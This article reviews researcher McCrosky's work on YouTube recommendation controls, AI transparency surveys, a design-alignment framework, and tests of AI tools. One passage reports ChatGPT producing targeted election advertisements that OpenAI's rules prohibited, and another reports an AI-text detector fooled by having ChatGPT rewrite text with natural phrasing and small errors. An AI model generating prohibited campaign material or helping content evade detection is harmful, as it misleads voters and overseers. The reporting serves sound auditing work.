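The two studies almost agree on "Don't recommend channel" and disagree sharply on "Not interested". YouTube is unlikely to have changed enough in two months to explain the disagreement, but the experiments differed in several ways. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, often on different subjects, while an automated account could reject the same topic dozens of times. The account also stopped watching the topic, whereas a person may reject one horror video and watch another the next day. Volunteers in every Mozilla group could still use YouTube's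 own controls. If those in the placebo group did, their recommendations would also have improved, making the tested controls look weaker.

The simulated accounts had short, simple histories, and each combination of topic and method had only five accounts, so each percentage came from about 50 recommendations. On the homepages of accounts assigned to the alt-right topic, for instance, "Not interested" reduced the share from 18% to zero, or from about nine videos to none. The result was consistent enough across the four topics to show that persistent use of the button can work. Ricks and McCrosky's experiment is better evidence of what happens when people use it occasionally.

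Liu and colleagues found no significant improvement in the recommendations beside a video, which fits Mozilla's weaker results there. They also found that "Don't recommend channel" almost eliminated recommendations from the rejected channels, but other channels on the same topic continued to appear.

They then surveyed American adults and weighted the answers by age and gender to match YouTube's users. About 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed, and only 35% knew of "Don't recommend channel". People who had used the controls rated the channel button most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, followed by removal from the watch history at 3.8, "Not interested" at 3.4 and "Dislike" at 2.5. The channel button and removal from the history also came first and second in Mozilla's field study, so these ratings were closer to its results than to the simulation's.

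### Asking in ordinary language

Both experiments describe YouTube as it worked in 2022, so they cannot show how well its controls work in 2026. More recent research has turned to controls that let people say what they want, much as Ricks and McCrosky had recommended. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites Mozilla's finding that existing controls are often ineffective, along with other research showing that people rarely use them. It also describes newer systems that reorder social media feeds according to values a user selects, such as "cheerful" or "knowledge", and an experiment in which people used language models to build their own feeds on the social network Bluesky.

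CTRL-Rec lets a user type a request such as "never recommend me war movies". The system then adds a term to the score that a conventional recommender gives each item:

score = usual score + weight × predicted fit with the request

Asking a large language model to judge this fit for every item would be far too slow on a site with billions of items, so Carroll and colleagues had one judge many examples in advance and trained two smaller models to imitate its judgements. One smaller model turns the request into an embedding, the other turns each item into an embedding, and multiplying the two gives the predicted fit. The system can prepare the item embeddings beforehand, so each request needs only one new embedding. This lets it search the whole catalogue for suitable items, while methods that only reorder a feed are limited to what the recommender has already selected.

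The researchers tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film rating site. Each participant spent eight minutes with ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus typed requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without. They rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without. They marked about the same share of films as interesting in both conditions.

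These participants were film enthusiasts choosing among mostly well-known titles, which is easier than filtering YouTube's constant supply of new videos. The sessions were also too short to test whether a request would still work months later. Mozilla's volunteers had often complained that unwanted videos disappeared for a while and then came back.

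## AI transparency, responsible technology and later roles, from late 2022

McCrosky's job at Thoughtworks Finland covered climate as well as AI. In Cord's December 2022 interview, *It's time to champion responsible tech*, McCrosky divided the climate work into "greening of tech", which cuts the emissions of computing, and "greening by tech", which uses computing to cut emissions elsewhere.

McCrosky cited an estimate that digital technology causes 4% of global emissions. Thoughtworks had created Cloud Carbon Footprint, an open-source tool that measures the emissions from a company's cloud computing, and it advised clients on how to reduce emissions and costs. As an example of greening by tech, McCrosky described Kittilä airport in Finland, where AI helped decide where aircraft should park. McCrosky said this reduced delays and emissions and saved about half a million euros. The interview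 gives no figure for the emissions, however, and reads more like promotion than independent reporting.

McCrosky said of the carbon tool, "What gets measured gets managed." Much of their writing on AI the following year was about what happens when developers choose the wrong measure.

### What AI developers said about transparency

On 15 March 2023 Mozilla published a study of AI transparency, which means giving the people affected by an AI system, and those who oversee it, information they can understand and act on. Ramak Molavi Vasse'i of Mozilla led and conducted the research. McCrosky co-wrote the report and contributed desk research and industry experience.

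*AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) draws on a survey of 52 people and interviews with seven more. The participants included engineers, data scientists and product managers, and all the survey respondents worked on transparency within their organisations. Only 19 completed all 48 questions, so many of the percentages describe about 20 people. One question has 55 recorded answers, three more than the number of survey participants, with no explanation.

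Of 24 respondents, 92% said they knew which metric their system optimised, but only 68% of 25 respondents thought the metric matched the system's stated goal. The other eight thought the two differed or doubted that the metric was appropriate. One said it took no account of vulnerable groups.

In the Thoughtworks press release *Mozilla Study Reveals AI Transparency is Rarely Prioritized Among Tech Builders*, McCrosky said this lack of confidence "helps explain worrying trends" such as discrimination and the spread of misinformation. Eight answers are weak evidence for this claim. Most participants were building systems for government, public services, health care or finance, so their doubts do little to explain why social media might amplify misinformation.

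The respondents had even less confidence in explainability tools. Many machine-learning models are too complex for people to follow, so developers use these tools to explain a model's decisions afterwards. LIME, for example, examines how a model behaves on cases similar to a given one to find what would change the decision. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and respondents reported that some explanations were misleading or wrong. Of the 19 who answered, twelve distrusted the tools outright and seven were sceptical or unsure.

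For high-stakes decisions, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky recommended models that experts can inspect directly. They cited computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of a short set of rules that predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts. They accepted that simple models are sometimes less accurate, but thought developers overestimate how often this is true.

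Respondents gave most of their information to clients and colleagues. None of the 26 who answered this part of the survey described giving any to regulators, journalists or campaign groups, and none was working on transparency for the general public. Accuracy was the leading motive for transparency work, while ethical guidelines came 11th out of 12, according to Thoughtworks. Legal compliance also ranked low. However, 14 of 16 respondents said their organisations assessed the privacy implications of their AI, while about seven of 15 had assessed its effects on individuals and society. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky attributed the progress on privacy to well-defined data protection law, and expected new EU laws to increase the pressure for transparency.

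They acknowledged that the sample could not represent AI developers in general. All the respondents already worked on transparency, so they were probably more interested in it than the wider industry was.

### Design, description and belief

McCrosky, in *Three lenses to help design better, socially responsible AI*, turned the concern about metrics into a method for examining AI systems. This Thoughtworks e-book from 2023 builds on the work of Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist who argues that people can understand complex systems through their goals, inputs, outputs and outcomes. McCrosky proposed comparing three descriptions of what a system does:

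| Function | Question | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | What does the system actually do? | Examine its metrics, training data, model architecture and source code; read design documents, if they are trustworthy; audit the system |
| Communicated | What do its developers or deployers say it does? | Read marketing, privacy policies, public documentation, and the instructions and help given to users |
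| Perceived | What do users and others affected believe it does? | Conduct surveys, interviews and focus groups; before launch, ask potential users to read the available information and discuss it |

The method's full name is the AI Design Alignment Analysis Framework. "Alignment" here means agreement between a system's design, its description and people's beliefs about it. In AI safety research, it usually means whether a system pursues the goals that people intend. If a company honestly described a dangerous system to users who understood it perfectly, McCrosky's comparison would show no mismatch.

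McCrosky suspected deceptive design or a lack of transparency when users' beliefs differed from what a company had communicated. McCrosky's example was a privacy policy that looks thorough and legally sound but is too evasive or complicated for users to learn what happens to their data. McCrosky held the developers and designers, not the users, responsible for the misunderstanding.

McCrosky was more critical of cases where users are wrong about what a system does, calling this deceptive design "in the most obvious and explicit sense", while allowing that users might only be poorly informed. Some systems may be too complex for users to understand well enough to use safely. McCrosky wanted industry standards or regulation for these, much as car buyers rely on regulators to assess safety rather than testing each model themselves.

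A system's design often differs from its description because of the metric chosen. McCrosky gave the example of a video site that is described as recommending videos users will find interesting and enjoy, but is designed to maximise the time they spend there. If a survey finds that users believe the description, both their beliefs and the description conflict with the design. If users have become cynical and assume that recommendations are just meant to keep them watching, only the description is wrong, and users at least know not to treat a recommendation as a sign of quality.

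### Goodhart's law

The site's owners may not have set out to deceive anyone. A system can only learn from something it can measure, and watch time is much easier to measure than enjoyment. It also seems a reasonable substitute, because people tend to stop watching videos they dislike. McCrosky used Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target, to explain the resulting problem.

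A hypothetical site has 1,000 videos. For 990 of them, people watch longer the more they enjoy the video, up to a maximum of 15 minutes. The other ten are inflammatory videos that hold viewers for 20 minutes but leave most of them wishing they had stopped. Watch time is still a good guide to enjoyment across the catalogue, because only 1% of the videos are exceptions. But if the site recommends the ten videos with the longest watch times, it will recommend the ten inflammatory ones.

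Creators then have a reason to make more videos like these. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky described a similar effect in advertising, where tricking people into clicking is generally easier than making an advertisement they find useful.

Their report applied the same reasoning to YouTube, which said its recommendations help users "discover more of the videos that you love". They acknowledged that they did not know exactly which metrics YouTube used. Outsiders can read a company's claims and survey its users, but they usually cannot inspect its system, so audits such as McCrosky's experiment with YouTube's user controls are necessary.

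McCrosky wrote that misalignment is "always significant", but the method gives no way to judge how serious it is. No metric captures enjoyment perfectly, so even a site that asked users to rate every video would be slightly misaligned. McCrosky's microtargeting essay had the same weakness. The method can also miss serious harm. A site that openly advertised its aim of keeping people watching as long as possible could pass the test and still promote extremist videos. McCrosky did say developers should use the method alongside others.

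### Is it enough to understand the design?

The e-book's conclusion that "understanding AI is as simple as understanding what it is designed to do" underestimates the difficulty. Developers choose a model's architecture, training data and objective, but the model then learns patterns from the data and may behave in ways that nobody chose. For example, the proxies in McCrosky's microtargeting essay can make a model discriminate even if its developers never intended it to.

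In the e-book, McCrosky dealt with such cases by widening the meaning of design. Citing the essay, they argued that collecting rich data is usually a choice to infer sensitive characteristics, and therefore to build a discriminatory system unless the developers prevent it. If "design" includes all the consequences of the developers' choices, then understanding the design may be enough, but it is no longer simple, because someone has to test the system to discover those consequences. Kroll's approach allows for this because it includes outputs and outcomes as well as goals.

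McCrosky conceded that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT are harder to analyse because they lack a single purpose, but argued that many of the same tools apply when a company builds one into a specific product. An auditor can compare a customer-service chatbot's answers with the job it is supposed to do. Testing is still necessary, because the auditor cannot infer from that job how the chatbot will respond to an unusual request. McCrosky's advice to find out what a system optimises before trying to explain its individual decisions therefore works better as a starting point than as a complete method.

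### Return to Mozilla

Thoughtworks lists McCrosky among its alumni but gives no departure date. McCrosky probably left between March 2023, when they spoke for the company, and early 2024, when they signed a Mozilla post as an independent researcher. The post was for Open Source Research and Investigations, a Mozilla Foundation division that began in June 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The division's first task was to study how online platforms influence elections in the Global South.

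AI4Media lists McCrosky as Principal Researcher in that division. The listing is undated, but the work it mentions, on generative AI in elections and tools for detecting AI-made content, matches Mozilla's publications from 2024. The title and the description "independent researcher" leave it unclear whether McCrosky was an employee or a contractor.

The early 2024 post describes a test of OpenAI's rules on political content. OpenAI prohibited using ChatGPT for campaigning, including material aimed at specific demographics. On 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its approach to that year's elections, McCrosky asked ChatGPT for personalised advertisements relevant to the US election. They reported for Mozilla (2024) that this took about five minutes with an ordinary paid subscription and no special tricks. In the e-book's terms, OpenAI's description of its system did not match what the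 system did.

McCrosky inferred that OpenAI had not trained or instructed the model to refuse such requests, though moderators might still have reviewed them later. The experiment did not test whether the advertisements would persuade anyone, which McCrosky left for future research. Simon and Altay (2025) later argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted in the 2024 elections.

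### Testing a detector of AI-written text

McCrosky then turned to the problem of identifying AI-made content. In Mozilla's *Navigating the Information Ecosystem in the Age of Generative AI*, dated 12 March 2024 on Mozilla's *Research Blog*, they compared provenance tools with AI detectors. Provenance tools record how content was made. For example, a compatible camera attaches a cryptographic signature to a photograph, and compatible editing software adds a record of each change. AI detectors examine the finished content and estimate whether AI created or altered it.

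Provenance tools help little with photographs from the many cameras that lack the technology. Some people also need to remain untraceable, such as those gathering evidence of abuses under a repressive government. Detectors can examine any content but make mistakes, and people can disguise AI output to evade them. McCrosky concluded that technical tools would never be a complete solution, and that society would also need education, fact-checking and publishers people trust. Two weeks earlier, *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a report McCrosky helped review, had reached a similar conclusion about watermarks and labels.

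Mozilla's *Who Wrote That?* reported one of the detector tests promised in the post. McCrosky probably wrote this article too, since it continues the series and refers back to the election experiment. Mozilla tested Binoculars, a free detector whose creators at the University of Maryland reported that it caught over 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one human-written text in 10,000. On a public dataset of 990,000 human-written and 340,000 AI-written texts, Mozilla found that it caught only 43% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about one in 140 of the human ones.

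If AI had written 100 of a university's 10,000 student essays, the creators' figures imply that Binoculars would flag about 90 AI-written essays and one honest one. At the rates Mozilla found, it would flag 43 AI-written essays and about 69 honest ones, so most of the accused students would be innocent.

Abhimanyu Hans, the Binoculars paper's lead author, offered three possible explanations: older AI models had written much of the dataset, many texts were not the ideal length, and some might not be in English. The age of the models could explain why Binoculars missed AI texts, but not why it flagged human ones. When Mozilla repeated the test with texts of about the length Hans recommended, the false positive rate fell to 0.4%, still 40 times the published rate. A casual check found only English texts.

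The detector was also easy to fool. It correctly identified a set of ChatGPT's political advertisements as AI-written, but classified them as human-written after ChatGPT rewrote them with more natural language and small errors.

The article described such limitations as "inherent to the problem", a broad conclusion to draw from one free tool. According to Chicago Booth, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas later tested three commercial detectors and an open-source model on about 2,000 human-written passages and AI versions of them. Their results were more favourable and suggested that schools and employers could make practical use of detectors.

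The post of 12 March 2024 is McCrosky's latest firmly dated publication. No post, paper or public statement from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, so it is uncertain whether they still work with Mozilla. Their known writing on AI risk covers topics such as discrimination, misinformation and manipulation, and they do not appear to have published a view on whether humans could lose control of advanced AI.

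### Access to platforms' data

According to AI4Media, McCrosky also advised on technology policy, especially the EU's Digital Services Act, which includes rules on data access for researchers. No publication shows what that advice was, but McCrosky and Geurkink had called for laws on researcher access in their 2021 YouTube report, and *AI Transparency in Practice* described such access as essential.

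The DSA's access rules apply to the largest platforms and search engines. Some of them cover public data, such as posts that anyone can see. Mozilla's *New Research* (2024), a review of 19 platforms by Mozilla and the National Conference on Citizenship, found that access varied widely and that the platforms had no shared definition of "public data". *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which included interviews with 19 researchers, also found significant problems with access. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta may have broken these rules. If it confirms the finding, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).

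Approved researchers can also request non-public data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules that came into force on 29 October 2025. In principle, this could include internal records of recommendations, which McCrosky's YouTube studies lacked. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, researchers apply to a national regulator, either in their own institution's country or in the country where the platform is established. TikTok states in *Vetted researcher data access* that it accepts no direct applications and that the final request must come from the Irish regulator. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues write in *The Great Data Standoff* that the process is hard to put into practice, despite high expectations that it would give researchers unprecedented access.
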